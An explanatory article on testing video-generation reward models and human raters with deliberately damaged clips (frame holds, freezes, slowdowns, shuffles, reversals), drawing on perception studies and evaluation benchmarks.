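The motion-aware reward in the last row receives the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. Li and colleagues trained it to score original edits above held, frozen and jittered versions. In a jittered version, every frame has a small random shift and rotation. When trained without jittered clips, the reward rejected jitter only 53 per cent of the time, because it had learned to reward movement of any kind.

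### What tuning did to the motion

The researchers then tuned editing models against these rewards, computing gradients only through the last denoising step. With the composite as the reward, the editor UniVideo lost 61 per cent of the motion in edits that had contained real movement before tuning. Its edits also matched the instruction text slightly better, so a team that checked only instruction-following would have seen an improvement.

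The 61 per cent figure almost certainly comes from only six videos. The paper reports that the motion-aware reward preserved more motion than the composite on every source in this group, with a one-sided sign test giving *p* = 0.016, and six sources out of six would give (1/2)⁶ = 0.0156. Over all the UniVideo sources, the loss was 28 per cent.

Whether tuning increases or reduces motion also depends on the model. On CogVideoX-2b, a second video model, tested with eight sources, tuning against the composite increased motion by 19 per cent. Tuning against VideoScore reduced it by 42 per cent, and tuning against a reward based on RAFT reduced it by 88 per cent. The motion-aware reward increased motion by 1 per cent on UniVideo's moving edits and by 9 per cent on CogVideoX-2b. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary outputs, without changing any weights, caused no comparable loss of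 motion in the outputs tested.

The human raters saw only holds, flow-swaps and untuned outputs, not the tuned edits. The study therefore shows that people object to held frames and that tuning can remove motion, but it did not measure whether people object when tuning removes motion.

### How much weight the votes can bear

A 96 per cent preference is large enough that most of the usual doubts about a small study matter little. Dropping the "about the same" answers is a more serious concern, because that is the answer a rater who misses the fault would give. If 50 of the 150 hold-2 answers had been "about the same" and 96 of the other 100 had favoured the original, the paper would still report 96 per cent, although raters would have caught the fault only 64 per cent of the time.

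Li and colleagues don't report how many answers they dropped, but their confidence interval of 92 to 98 around 96 per cent is possible only if they counted at least 133 of the 150 answers. So at most about 17 answers were "about the same", and at least 85 per cent of all answers favoured the original. This assumes that they calculated the interval from the votes they kept, which may not be true, because the control's interval matches 31 votes out of the full 50. Either nobody rated two genuine edits "about the same", which would be surprising, or the researchers handled those answers differently from their description.

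The intervals also treat every vote as independent, but five people judged each hold-2 pair, and each of the 25 raters cast about six of the 150 votes. If votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of their average would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if they were independent, and the 150 votes would carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. The lower end of the hold-2 interval would then drop from 92 to about 88 per cent. Allowing for differences between raters would widen the interval further, but hardly enough to bring the lower end near 50 per cent.

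The question itself is odd, because a jerky clip of someone in a red coat follows an instruction to make the coat red just as well as a smooth one does. Raters could reasonably have answered "about the same", as the annotators in *Diffusion-DRF* often did when asked about prompt fidelity. They chose the smooth clip anyway, which suggests the jerkiness was easy to see. But these two clips differed only in timing, so nothing else could decide the vote. Clips from before and after tuning may also differ in faces, colours and composition, and a rater may choose based on one of those without considering the movement.

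The setting also made the faults easier to find. Ninety of the 100 trials contained a damaged clip, so raters had many chances to learn what to look for, whereas an audit would scatter a few probes among many ordinary pairs. The clips looped side by side, so raters could compare the two movements repeatedly. The 96 per cent is probably close to the best that such raters could do with hold-2, and raters who see one clip at a time, and only once, will probably score lower.

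The control can't measure how often raters would report a difference where none exists, because two outputs of an editing model are different. If all five raters picked the first output in six pairs and the second in the other four, the result would be 60 per cent, close to the published figure, even though nobody was guessing. A better control would pair a clip with a re-encoded copy of itself. The flow-swap result is also ambiguous. Repeatedly warping one frame tends to stretch and smear it, so people may have rejected the damaged picture rather than the borrowed movement.

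The scored comparisons included no full freezes or slowed clips. People who rejected hold-4 would probably also reject a clip that never moves, but they might accept a slowed clip, because it can be perfectly smooth.

The two attention checks don't show that raters could judge motion. One put a genuine edit beside a frozen black screen, and the other put a genuine edit beside a clip scrambled with heavy noise. All 25 raters passed both, but a single still from each clip would have been enough to answer correctly. An ordinary frozen clip would have been just as easy to make and would have required some attention to movement.

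### How short a freeze people notice

Hold-2 and hold-4 are large faults. To make a milder probe, a team needs to know how short a freeze people still notice. The best-documented experiments come from television and internet video, but most of them measured how much a freeze lowers the rating rather than whether viewers noticed it.

Van Kester, Xiao and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating the impact of single and multiple freezes on video quality*, showed 23 people 20-second clips at 25 frames a second. The clips came from an action film, an animation, a sports programme and a film of people talking. Except in the untouched versions, each clip froze once, about halfway through, for between 0.12 and 3 seconds. In some versions the action resumed where it had stopped, and in others it skipped ahead to where it would have been without the freeze. Viewers rated both kinds about equally. Probe makers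 can therefore overwrite frames, which keeps the clip's length the same, apparently without making the freeze less realistic or less severe.

They fitted the mean rating on the five-point scale, for a freeze of *t* milliseconds, with the curve

4.40 − 6.35 / (1 + (4400/*t*)^0.72).

The curve gives 4.4 for no freeze, 4.0 for 0.12 seconds, 3.5 for 0.36 seconds, 2.8 for one second and 1.7 for three. The researchers took 3.5 as the limit of acceptable quality, so 0.36 seconds is the longest freeze that viewers found acceptable on average. This is not a detection threshold, since the drop of almost half a grade at 0.12 seconds suggests that some viewers noticed even a three-frame freeze.

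The limit also varies considerably between studies. Van Kester and colleagues applied the same calculation to an earlier experiment and got 0.53 seconds. They also point out that no mean rating fell below 3.5 in Huynh-Thu and Ghanbari's *No-reference temporal quality metric for video impaired by frame freezing artefacts* (2009), where freezes lasted up to 0.8 seconds. The studies used different clips, rating scales and viewing rules, so none of these numbers applies directly to generated video.

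Viewers rate a clip with several short stops lower than a clip with one long stop of the same total length. In an experiment by Ricardo Pastrana-Vidal's group that van Kester and colleagues describe, a clip with eight stops of 0.16 seconds got lower ratings than one with a single stop of 1.28 seconds. Van Kester and colleagues turned this into a rule that a clip with *n* stops gets about the same rating as a clip with one stop lasting *n*^(1/2.16) times the total length of the *n* stops.

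A burst freeze at 16 frames a second has four stops of 0.19 seconds, or 0.75 seconds in all, which counts under the rule as one stop of about 1.4 seconds. The version of the curve for repeated freezes then predicts a rating of about 2.4, compared with 3.0 for a single stop of 0.75 seconds. For the two-second stop in a segment freeze, the single-freeze curve predicts about 2.1, so both probes should be conspicuous. These estimates are rough because the rule was tested on only four people and the single-freeze clips were four times as long as a typical generated clip. A stop takes up a larger share of a five-second clip and leaves viewers less time to forgive it, so it may lower the rating even more.

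A cut to another scene can hide a freeze. Pastrana-Vidal, Gicquel and colleagues (2004) measured detection directly in *Temporal masking effect on dropped frames at video scene cuts*, using a four-alternative forced choice, in which viewers pick the faulty item out of four and would be right a quarter of the time by guessing. Dropped frames were harder to detect near a cut, more so just before it than just after. Van Kester and colleagues placed their freezes at scene changes, so the same freezes in the middle of a shot might have bothered their viewers more. Most short generated clips have no cuts, but in one that does, the freeze should go well away from them.

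The closest thing to a threshold for regular holds comes from research on cinema frame rates. *High Frame Rate Psychophysics* tested 77 observers to measure the just noticeable difference (JND), the size of change that observers detect at a stated level of reliability. For a change from 24 frames a second, the threshold lay between 26 and 28. An increase of that size shortens each picture from 42 milliseconds to between 36 and 38, whereas going from 16 frames a second to hold-2 lengthens each picture by 62 milliseconds. The comparison is imperfect because the observers were comparing smoother motion with motion that was already fairly smooth, and their answers were much less consistent from starting points of 48 and 72 frames a second. Still, given how much larger the change to hold-2 is, it is unsurprising that almost everyone in Li and colleagues' study rejected it.

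The effect of hold-N depends on the clip's frame rate. Hold-2, which shows each picture for two frames, leaves 15 pictures a second in a 30-frame-per-second clip and 8 in a 16-frame-per-second clip. A team that applies a result from one generator to another should match how many milliseconds each picture stays on screen. For a milder probe than hold-2 at 16 frames a second, the team can freeze the picture once for two or three frames in the middle of a movement and measure how many raters notice.

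### When a freeze is invisible

Van Kester and colleagues used four kinds of clip, and viewers gave the highest ratings to the frozen clips of people talking. They say this was probably because there was little movement to interrupt. Slower objects jump less when the picture restarts. If an object moves *v* pixels per frame and the picture stops for *k* extra frames, the object jumps (*k* + 1)*v* pixels when the movement resumes. After a three-frame stop, a ball moving at 5 pixels per frame jumps 20 pixels, which is hard to overlook. A cloud drifting at a fifth of a pixel per frame jumps less than one pixel, which no rater could be expected to see.

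The person making the probe should measure movement at the exact place where the freeze will go. An average over the whole clip can mislead, particularly for burst freezes, which are placed at random. If someone waves, stands still for two seconds and then sits down, freezes that fall in the pause remove no movement, so a clip meant to have four faults may have only two. It is safer to compare each held frame with the frames it replaces and to move any freeze where they are nearly the same.

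Pixel differences alone are not a reliable guide, however. Grain or shimmer changes pixels across the whole picture even when nobody moves, and when it suddenly stops, an attentive rater may notice a freeze that interrupted no action. Leaves fluttering in a corner also produce large differences, but raters watching the main subject may ignore them. A talking face moves by only a few pixels, yet a held frame can look wrong at once because people know so well how lips and eyes should move. Before a probe goes into a study, someone should watch it beside its untouched clip and keep it only if a person who knows where to look can see the fault.

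Drawn animation needs a separate check because animators often keep each drawing on the screen for two frames, and a generator trained on their work may do the same. If these pairs of frames line up with the pairs hold-2 creates, hold-2 leaves the clip unchanged, and hold-4 is needed to alter it.

These checks matter most when a generator's clips have already lost their movement, as they had by step 1000 in Su and colleagues' run. If a team made frozen probes from a random selection of such clips, most of the clips would have little or no movement to remove.

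## Slowed clips

Slowed probes imitate a partial loss of movement better than frozen or hold-N clips do, because slowing can reduce the movement while keeping it smooth. But they are harder to make well, and people are surprisingly bad at noticing the slowing.

### Three ways to slow a clip

To run a clip at a fraction *r* of its speed, frame *t* of the probe must show what the original showed at position *s* = *rt*. The trouble is that *s* is usually not a whole number. At one-fifth speed, frame 7 of the probe falls at position 1.4, between frames 1 and 2 of the original, where no picture exists. There are three common ways to fill the gap:

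- **Repeating frames** means rounding down and showing frame 1 again.
- **Blending neighbours** means mixing the two frames pixel by pixel, here 60 per cent of frame 1 and 40 per cent of frame 2. Li and colleagues made a fivefold slowdown in this way, with *s* = 0.2*t*.
- **Motion-compensated interpolation** uses software that estimates how each part of the picture moves from frame 1 to frame 2, and draws a new frame with everything four-tenths of the way along.

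Repeating frames makes the movement stutter. At 16 frames a second, a fivefold slowdown leaves about three new pictures a second. A slowdown of 10 per cent repeats one frame in every ten, but this produces a small hitch every 0.6 seconds, which a rater may notice without noticing the slowdown. A faster screen makes the hitches smaller. Rossi, Montanaro and de’Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, slowed 30-frame-per-second videos on a screen that refreshed 60 times a second, so they could extend a frame by just 17 milliseconds. Their viewers said the videos looked smooth. A team with 16-frame-per-second clips can get the same fine control by saving both the probe and the untouched clip at 60 frames a second.

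Blending produces double images. If a ball moves 5 pixels per frame, the blended frames show two faint balls 5 pixels apart. In a fivefold slowdown every fifth frame is a clean original, so the picture also pulses between sharp and smeared about three times a second. These artefacts make reward models' scores for such clips hard to interpret. VideoScore rated the original above Li and colleagues' blended slowdown in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for hold-2, but the double images, rather than the slowness, may have lowered the blended clips' scores. VideoReward's motion-quality score was higher for the original in only 11 per cent of cases. Li and colleagues' own motion-aware reward was higher for the original in 95 per cent, although they had not trained it on slowed clips.

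Interpolation gives the smoothest result, but the software has to estimate what was hidden behind a moving object, and it can smear or tear fast-moving parts. Rossi and colleagues avoided it because they thought it might make the motion look unnatural. Generated clips are probably harder to interpolate, because if a hand gains a finger between two frames, there is no real movement for the software to track. To stop raters from recognising the probe by these flaws, a team can put the comparison clip through the same software at *s* = *t* + 0.5, which redraws every frame without changing the speed.

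None of the three methods corrects motion blur. If a camera's shutter stays open for half of each frame, a moving object leaves a streak half as long as the distance it covers from one frame to the next. After a fivefold slowdown, the object covers only a fifth of that distance per frame, so the same streak is two and a half times as long as the new distance. In *The Pulse of Motion*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to estimate a video's speed from its movement. The program made larger errors when they left simulated blur and other camera effects out of its training. People may also use blur to judge speed.

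Slowing also cuts off the end of the action if the clip has to stay the same length. A five-second clip shows only the first two and a half seconds of the original at half speed, and only the first second at one-fifth speed. If the prompt asks for a man to walk to a door and open it, the slowed man may never reach the door, and a rater may mark the clip down for ignoring the prompt. A longer probe would preserve the action, but its length would let raters identify it as a probe. Continuous actions, such as running or stirring a pot, are safer because they look much the same wherever the clip stops.

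### How much slowing people notice

*Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match* (de’Sperati and Baud Bovy, 2017) reports the most relevant experiment. Five groups of 25 psychology students watched the same ten-minute recording of a football match. One group saw it at normal speed and the others at 0.88, 0.96, 1.04 or 1.12 times that speed, with the pitch of the commentary corrected. The students expected questions about the match and did not know that the speed might be wrong.

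Afterwards the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions. None of the 100 students who had watched at an altered speed mentioned it when asked whether anything in the video was strange, or even whether its colour, shape or motion was strange. When asked directly about speed, 15 per cent answered correctly, no better than chance. Finally, everyone had to say whether the video had been too slow or too fast. From these answers de’Sperati and Baud Bovy estimated a just noticeable difference of 17.6 per cent, but the estimate is very uncertain because each person gave only one answer. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 9.8 to 73 per cent.

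In a second experiment, 100 of the students judged the speed of short segments from the same match. Each did 56 trials at seven speeds, from 15 per cent too slow to 15 per cent too fast, and never saw a segment labelled as normal. The JND was 8.8 per cent, with an interval from 8.1 to 9.4. Paying attention to speed therefore seems to have roughly halved the threshold. Neither added commentary nor experience of football made a significant difference.

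These thresholds may not apply exactly to generated clips. The match was filmed from far away, and de’Sperati and Baud Bovy suggest that people might be more sensitive to changes in speed in close-ups of human movement and less sensitive to them in flowing water, though they tested neither. The students in the first experiment also had ten minutes to get used to the altered speed, whereas a rater sees a generated clip for a few seconds.

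Raters can notice slowing more easily in a side-by-side comparison than in either experiment. If a clip and a copy slowed by 10 per cent start together, the copy is half a second behind after five seconds, and a rater can see one runner's foot land before the other's. Clips from before and after tuning usually show different runners, so raters have no such lag to notice. Success with matched pairs will therefore overstate how well raters can notice slowing between those clips. A team can get a fairer estimate by showing the slowed probe beside a different clip made from the same prompt, but it then needs many pairs to average out existing differences in speed.

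### What speed looks natural

A rater who calls a slowed clip "too slow" may not have detected the slowing, because people also say this about videos at their true speed. Rossi and colleagues asked viewers to adjust a video until it seemed to run at the speed at which it was filmed. In the first of three experiments, 12 people adjusted four 30-second clips, starting from random speeds. On average, they set a man jumping 9 per cent too fast, the same man dribbling a ball 3 per cent too fast, and a walk filmed from the walker's viewpoint 4 per cent too fast. They set sea waves 25 per cent too fast, so a rater who calls a slowed clip of the sea too slow might well have said the same of the original. Over all three experiments, the average bias ranged from 2 per cent for the walker's view to 32 per cent for physical motion such as waves.

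Picture size made no overall difference in that experiment, even at a quarter of the original width. This is reassuring for online studies, where raters' screens vary in size.

Sperl describes a different bias in a 2025 conference abstract, *From slow motion to time lapse*. Viewers overestimated the speed of slow-motion clips and underestimated the speed of time-lapse clips, and the errors grew as the clips got further from normal speed. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The two results are compatible, since a viewer can find normal footage slightly slow and still underestimate how slow a slow-motion clip is. If Sperl's finding holds for generated video, raters asked for a numerical estimate of how much a clip is slowed will underestimate it. Asking them which of two clips is slower avoids this problem.

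"Natural speed" is harder to judge in generated clips because many of them are already slow. Gao and colleagues used their program to estimate the frame rate at which each generated clip would run at real-life speed. For all 17 generator configurations they tested, the average estimate was higher than the actual frame rate. Veo 3.1 Fast, for example, makes clips at 24 frames a second, but the estimate was 35.8, so its clips run at about two-thirds of real speed. Sora 2 was closer, with an actual rate of 30 and an estimate of 36.2. The program's average error on real videos was 9 per cent. Its accuracy on generated clips can't be checked directly, because nobody knows the true speed of a generated scene.

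Speed also varied between clips from the same generator, with a standard deviation of 25 to 52 per cent of the mean, depending on the generator. Some of this variation must come from errors in the estimates, but even with half as much, a rater who sees each clip alone would not notice a 10 per cent slowdown. A slowed clip from a fast-running batch could still be faster than the average untouched clip.

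### Why slowed probes need a graded series

A slowdown of 10 per cent is useless as an attention check. If raters aren't told to watch the speed, careful and careless ones will both miss it, as all the students in the first football experiment missed changes of up to 12 per cent. Even a direct question doesn't help much. Suppose the JND, *J*, is the slowdown that people identify correctly 75 per cent of the time when they must choose between "too slow" and "too fast", which is the usual convention. A logistic curve, the kind that de’Sperati and Baud Bovy fitted, then predicts that the share of correct answers for a slowdown *d* is

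1 / (1 + 3^(−*d*/*J*)),

if there is no bias towards either answer. With *d* = 10 and *J* = 8.8, the result is 78 per cent. If a study had three such checks and dropped anyone who failed one, it would lose about half of its attentive raters, since 0.78³ is 0.47. One in eight people who were simply guessing would pass.

A series of slowdowns is more informative, because large ones show whether raters are paying attention and small ones show how slight a slowdown they can detect. The table gives the formula's results for a five-second clip at each of the two football thresholds.

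| Slowdown | Original action shown | Correct answers if JND is 8.8% | Correct answers if JND is 17.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 s | 65% | 58% |
| 10% | 4.5 s | 78% | 65% |
| 20% | 4 s | 92% | 78% |
| 30% | 3.5 s | 98% | 87% |
| 50% | 2.5 s | over 99% | 96% |

The predictions in the rows beyond 15 per cent are extrapolated from smaller changes, and real raters will do a little worse than predicted in the bottom row because everyone sometimes presses the wrong button. The predictions are still good enough for planning. A team could use slowdowns of 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent and expect the detection rate to rise with each step. If it stays near chance even at 50 per cent, the raters are probably not watching or have misunderstood the question. Raters who catch the 30 and 50 per cent slowdowns but miss the 10 per cent one are behaving like ordinary attentive viewers.

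All the clips in the series should be slowed by the same method. Otherwise, differences in the artefacts could change the detection rate. It is best to leave out prompts that ask for slow motion or for scenes with little movement, as Gao and colleagues did when they chose prompts for their benchmark.

### How slow motion changes the next judgement

Watching slow motion changes what looks normal afterwards. For *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, Mather, Sharman and Parsons (2017) filmed people walking along a high street and running in the London Marathon. Participants watched one of these videos for 30 seconds at 0.48, 0.96 or 1.44 times its real speed. They then saw a clip lasting about half a second and said whether the people in it were moving slower or faster than natural. Each session had 140 of these clips, and participants watched another five seconds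 of the first video before each new one to keep the effect going.

After slow motion, normal speed looked too fast, so clips had to run more slowly to look natural. The speeded-up video had the opposite effect, and the near-normal speed caused no shift. Only five people took part in each experiment, and one of them was usually an author, but the effect was clear for both walking and running. It also occurred when the test clips appeared on the other side of the screen from the first video. When the researchers scrambled the rows of pixels in the first video so that nobody could recognise a person, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

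Participants might have become more willing to answer "faster" after watching slow motion. Mather and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the shift, because it depended on how fast the figures moved across the eye, which people find very hard to judge. Mather and Parsons (2018) later used moving dots that represent a walking person, and concluded in *Adaptation reveals sensory and decision components* that both vision and decision-making contribute. Telling raters to ignore the earlier clips therefore probably won't remove the effect completely.

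Such effects may outlast a single clip. In the second football experiment, the speed that looked natural to the students was correlated with the speed at which they had watched the match in the first experiment. It also differed by about three percentage points between students who saw the segments in one order and those who saw them in the reverse order.

In a rating study, a slowed probe could therefore affect the ratings of the clips that follow it. A slightly slow clip from a tuned generator may look normal after the probe, which would hide the fault that the study is meant to detect. A lively clip from the original generator may look hurried. One five-second probe is much shorter than the 30 seconds that Mather and colleagues used, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on raters of generated video. But six slowed probes in a row add up to 30 seconds, and a long run of clips from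 a generator whose motion has become slower could have the same effect without any probes.

Adaptation should distort side-by-side comparisons less than single ratings, because the rater sees both clips in the same adapted state. If both look 10 per cent faster than they are, the slower one still looks slower. But the rater's preference could change, because the clip that looked natural before adaptation may now look rushed.

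### When raters like the slower clip

Some raters will see that a clip is slow and choose it anyway. According to *DenseDPO*, this happens because generators' slow clips tend to be clean, while their lively ones often contain distorted limbs or flicker. The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator without a reward model. People compare pairs of clips, and the training makes the generator more likely to produce clips like the ones they chose. If they keep choosing the slower clip because it has fewer errors, the generator learns to make slow clips.

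To fix this, the researchers gave annotators pairs of clips with matching motion. They mixed a real video with a large amount of random noise and had the generator remove the noise. Doing this twice with different noise produced two clips with the same overall movement but different details. Annotators then compared the clips one second at a time. In over 60 per cent of pairs, each clip was better for at least one second, which a single verdict on the whole pair would have hidden.

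The table shows the dynamic degree after each kind of training on two sets of prompts chosen for their movement.

| Training | VideoJAM-bench (128 prompts) | MotionBench (419 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 84.16 | 83.69 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.25 | 72.55 |
| DPO with matched motion | 84.69 | 79.95 |
| Matched motion and one-second verdicts | 85.38 | 84.73 |

The researchers base their claim that annotators favour slow clips on observation and did not test it by deliberately slowing clips. The table supports the claim indirectly, because when annotators could no longer choose the slower clip, the loss of motion disappeared on one set of prompts and shrank by about two-thirds on the other. However, the matched pairs came from real videos with plenty of movement, which may also have reduced the loss.

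Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, found a similar conflict in the scores of a reward model that they had trained on human judgements. Clips with more motion tended to get lower scores for visual quality. They kept the mismatched pairs but changed how much each clip counts in the training. If *m* is the preferred clip's motion score minus the other clip's, with object and camera motion added together, the preferred clip gets the weight

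0.5 + 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)),

and the rejected clip gets 2 minus that. When both clips move equally, each has a weight of 1. If the preferred clip scores two points lower for motion, its weight falls to 0.62 and the other's rises to 1.38, so the generator learns less from a winner that barely moves.

The dynamic degree of the generator VideoCrafter2 rose from 42.50 to 43.26 after training with this correction. An earlier method, VideoDPO, had reduced it to 32.64. VideoDPO also used a different scorer to choose the preferred clips, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference.

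People do not seem to like slowness for its own sake. Gao and colleagues showed more than 15 participants the same generated clips at their original speed and at a corrected speed, which was usually faster, and asked how natural the timing looked. The preference scores from 1,490 comparisons were 44.2 per cent for clips with one correction throughout, 36.9 per cent for clips whose correction varied from moment to moment, and 19.0 per cent for the originals. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that a uniformly corrected clip would be preferred to its original about 70 per cent of the time (44.2/(44.2 + 19.0) = 0.70). The picture content was the same at either speed, so the slow version was no cleaner. Annotators in *DenseDPO* compared clips that differed in both speed and errors, and they seem to have accepted slowness in exchange for a cleaner picture.

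A half-speed probe that runs as long as the original shows only the first half of the original, so it leaves out any error in the second half. As with a frozen clip that hides an error, the rater may have a good reason to prefer the probe and may still know that it is slow.

A slowed probe therefore needs two questions: "Which clip do you prefer?" and "Which clip moves more slowly?" The speed question should offer only the two clips as answers, so that unsure raters have to guess. Raters should give all their preferences before they see any question about speed. Once they know speed matters, they will watch for it in every later pair, and their preferences will no longer show what they would have noticed unprompted.

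## Shuffled and flickering clips

A few lines of code can shuffle a clip or make it flicker, but it is harder to tell what raters noticed when they caught either fault.

### Four ways to reorder a clip

- A **global shuffle** puts all the frames in random order.
- A **neighbour swap** exchanges the frames in pairs, so the clip shows frames 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 and so on.
- A **block shuffle** cuts the clip into a few blocks, keeps the frames inside each block in order, and rearranges the blocks.
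- A **reversal** plays the clip backwards.

Clips can also be partly shuffled. *VQAThinker* (2025), which trains a model to assess video quality, includes a local shuffle that mixes the frames within short windows of, for example, four frames. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) tests measures of human movement by shuffling 10 to 100 per cent of the frames, which gives a graded series like the one for slowed clips.

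The table compares the four basic recipes for a five-second clip of 80 frames. The second column gives the share of all 3,160 possible pairs of frames that are still in their original order. The third counts how many of the 79 pairs of consecutive frames in the altered clip were also next to each other in the original.

| Version | Pairs in the right order | Joins between original neighbours |
|---|---|---|
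| Untouched | 100% | 79 |
| Neighbour swap | 99% | 40 |
| Block shuffle (four blocks, in the order 2, 4, 1, 3) | 62% | 76 |
| Global shuffle | about 50% | about 2 |
| Reversal | 0% | 79, all backwards |

Swapping neighbouring frames barely changes the order of events, but it makes the picture jump back one frame and then forward three, eight times a second. Shuffling blocks of frames changes the order much more and adds only three cuts.

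*KeyFrame-Compass* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly grades video generators on the order of events. It gives a generator a series of still images to work into a video, finds when each image appears, and computes Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for reverse order to 1 for the correct order. Without ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order. With detailed prompts, Seedance 2.0 scored 0.984 on this measure and Wan2.7-I2V scored 0.748. Generators can therefore put events in the wrong order, although Wan2.7-I2V had a harder task because it accepts only one image and had to recover the order from a grid.

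Researchers originally used reordered clips to test software. In 2018, Unterthiner, van Steenkiste and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*. FVD compares two sets of videos, usually real and generated ones. A network trained to recognise human actions turns each video into a list of numbers, and each set then has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The distance between the sets is

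|μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To check that FVD responded to timing as well as to picture quality, the researchers damaged real videos in four ways, each at several strengths. They swapped frames with their neighbours, swapped frames from anywhere in the clip, interleaved frames from different videos, and switched to another video partway through. The two kinds of swap are still useful for probes. Interleaving and switching are not, because they bring in frames from another scene and a few stills would give them away.

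### Scores that take no account of order

Suppose a ball moves across four frames, A to D, at positions 0, 10, 20 and 30 pixels. A reward model that scores each frame as a separate image gives the frames 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7.

| Order shown | Average frame score | Average jump of the ball | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D (untouched) | 0.75 | 10 pixels | 6 of 6 |
| B A D C (neighbour swap) | 0.75 | 16.7 pixels | 4 of 6 |
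| C D A B (block shuffle) | 0.75 | 16.7 pixels | 2 of 6 |
| B D A C (global shuffle) | 0.75 | 23.3 pixels | 3 of 6 |
| D C B A (reversal) | 0.75 | 10 pixels | 0 of 6 |

Reordering frames that are scored independently doesn't change their average score, as with the frame-by-frame HPSv3 reward. This is true for any number of frames and any such scoring method, so a better image model would not make the average sensitive to frame order.

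Comparing neighbouring frames detects most shuffles, as the third column shows, but it does not detect a reversal. The distance from frame A to frame B is the same as the distance from B to A, so a clip played backwards has the same jumps between frames. Any measure that ignores the order of the two frames in a pair has this limitation.

*Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) describes a score for telling real videos from generated ones, based on the statistics of differences between neighbouring frames. In tests on 400 real videos, reversing the clips or shuffling consecutive frames hardly changed the score, but inserting a black or white frame lowered it sharply.

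FVD is more sensitive to shuffling but also barely responds to reversal. *Dancing Stick Figures* (2026) reports FVD for sets of 128 videos, each 64 frames long. Two sets of undamaged videos were 114.7 apart. The distance rose to 620.8 for frozen videos and 520.7 for shuffled ones, but only to 120.1 for reversed ones. The network's outputs did differ between each video and its reversed copy, but only about a third as much as for freezing or shuffling.

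A team therefore can't use these measures to decide whether a reversed probe is obvious enough. A reward built from them also does little or nothing to train a generator to keep events in forward order.

### What gives a shuffled clip away

A rater who rejects a global shuffle may not know which frames should have come first. In a shuffled clip of 80 frames, neighboring frames were originally 27 frames apart on average. A ball that moved 5 pixels a frame now jumps about 135 pixels, 16 times a second, in no consistent direction. Shuffling also turns slow changes in light into flicker. Anyone watching will immediately notice the jumps and flicker and mark the clip down for them, as they would a faulty screen.

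Catching a global shuffle shows that the rater was watching and that the fault was visible on their screen. The shuffle is therefore suitable as a gold question, but catching it is almost no evidence that the rater follows the order of events. The neighbour swap has a similar problem, because it makes moving objects shudder but barely changes the order of events.

Block shuffles and reversals are better tests. In a block shuffle, the movement within each block is smooth and runs forwards, so the only things raters can notice besides the order are the three cuts. But most short generated clips have no cuts, so a rater may object to the cuts rather than the order.

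A control clip with the same number of cuts can separate the two. From an 80-frame clip, the team keeps four blocks of 17 frames and drops the four frames between neighboring blocks. The control shows the blocks in their original order, and the probe rearranges them. Both last 4.25 seconds, contain the same 68 frames and have three cuts. If raters mark the probe down more than the control, the order of the blocks is probably the reason. The match is imperfect because the cuts in the probe jump further than those in the control.

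The action also needs a recognizable order. When a woman picks up a cup, drinks and puts it down, the scene no longer makes sense if the blocks are rearranged. A rater who accepts a shuffled clip of a man running on a treadmill has missed very little, because all the blocks look alike.

Reversing a clip adds no cuts, flicker or jumps, and keeps every pair of neighbouring frames together. Only the direction of events changes, so a rater who catches the reversal must have used that direction. Finding suitable clips is difficult. Water pouring into a glass looks impossible backwards, but a swinging pendulum looks the same either way, and a person walking backwards is unusual but possible. Raters may also mark a reversed clip down only because it doesn't match the prompt. If the prompt describes a man sitting down and the clip shows him standing up, they may not notice that it runs backwards.

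### Reordered segments in long videos

*SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how well people notice misplaced events. It tested whether automatic judges could assess long videos, using people as the standard of comparison.

They began with captioned videos made by people, then damaged copies in ten ways, two of which concern timing. To break the order of events, they moved five of a video's segments to random positions. To remove movement, they had a language model pick segments whose captions mention moving objects, then replaced every frame in each one with the segment's middle frame. Across all ten kinds of damage, the benchmark's videos average 19 minutes, and the longest runs nearly three hours.

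Workers on Yahoo! Crowdsourcing, a Japanese site for small online jobs, saw the original and the damaged copy side by side with the full caption. They could jump to any point and replay it. They chose the better video on a named aspect, such as the order of events or the amount of movement, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Judge | Segments reordered | Segments made static |
|---|---|---|
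| People | 86.6% (± 4.0) | 95.9% (± 2.1) |
| GPT-5, given frames | 50.3% (± 4.1) | 35.3% (± 3.6) |
| GPT-5, given written descriptions | 43.5% (± 4.1) | 43.1% (± 3.8) |
| Qwen3-VL, given frames | 50.2% (± 4.1) | 50.0% (± 3.8) |
| CLIPScore | 50.5% (± 5.8) | 51.7% (± 5.4) |
| VideoScore | 46.3% (± 5.8) | 48.6% (± 5.4) |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. CLIPScore averages how well each frame matches the caption. Frame order doesn't affect that average, so CLIPScore is at chance for reordering, as expected.

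The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair than it looks because the model could not take in every frame. The researchers used software to divide each video into clips and gave GPT-5 only the centre frame of each. A segment made static shows its own middle frame throughout, so GPT-5 received much the same pictures from both versions and could hardly tell that one was static. This would explain a result near 50 per cent, but not one as low as 35.3 per cent. The software may have found different clip boundaries in the two versions, with the frames from the static version happening to fit the caption better.

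The reordering result is better evidence of a weakness in GPT-5. The model received the centre frames in order, so a moved segment should have shown up as frames in the wrong place, yet the model did no better than guessing. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

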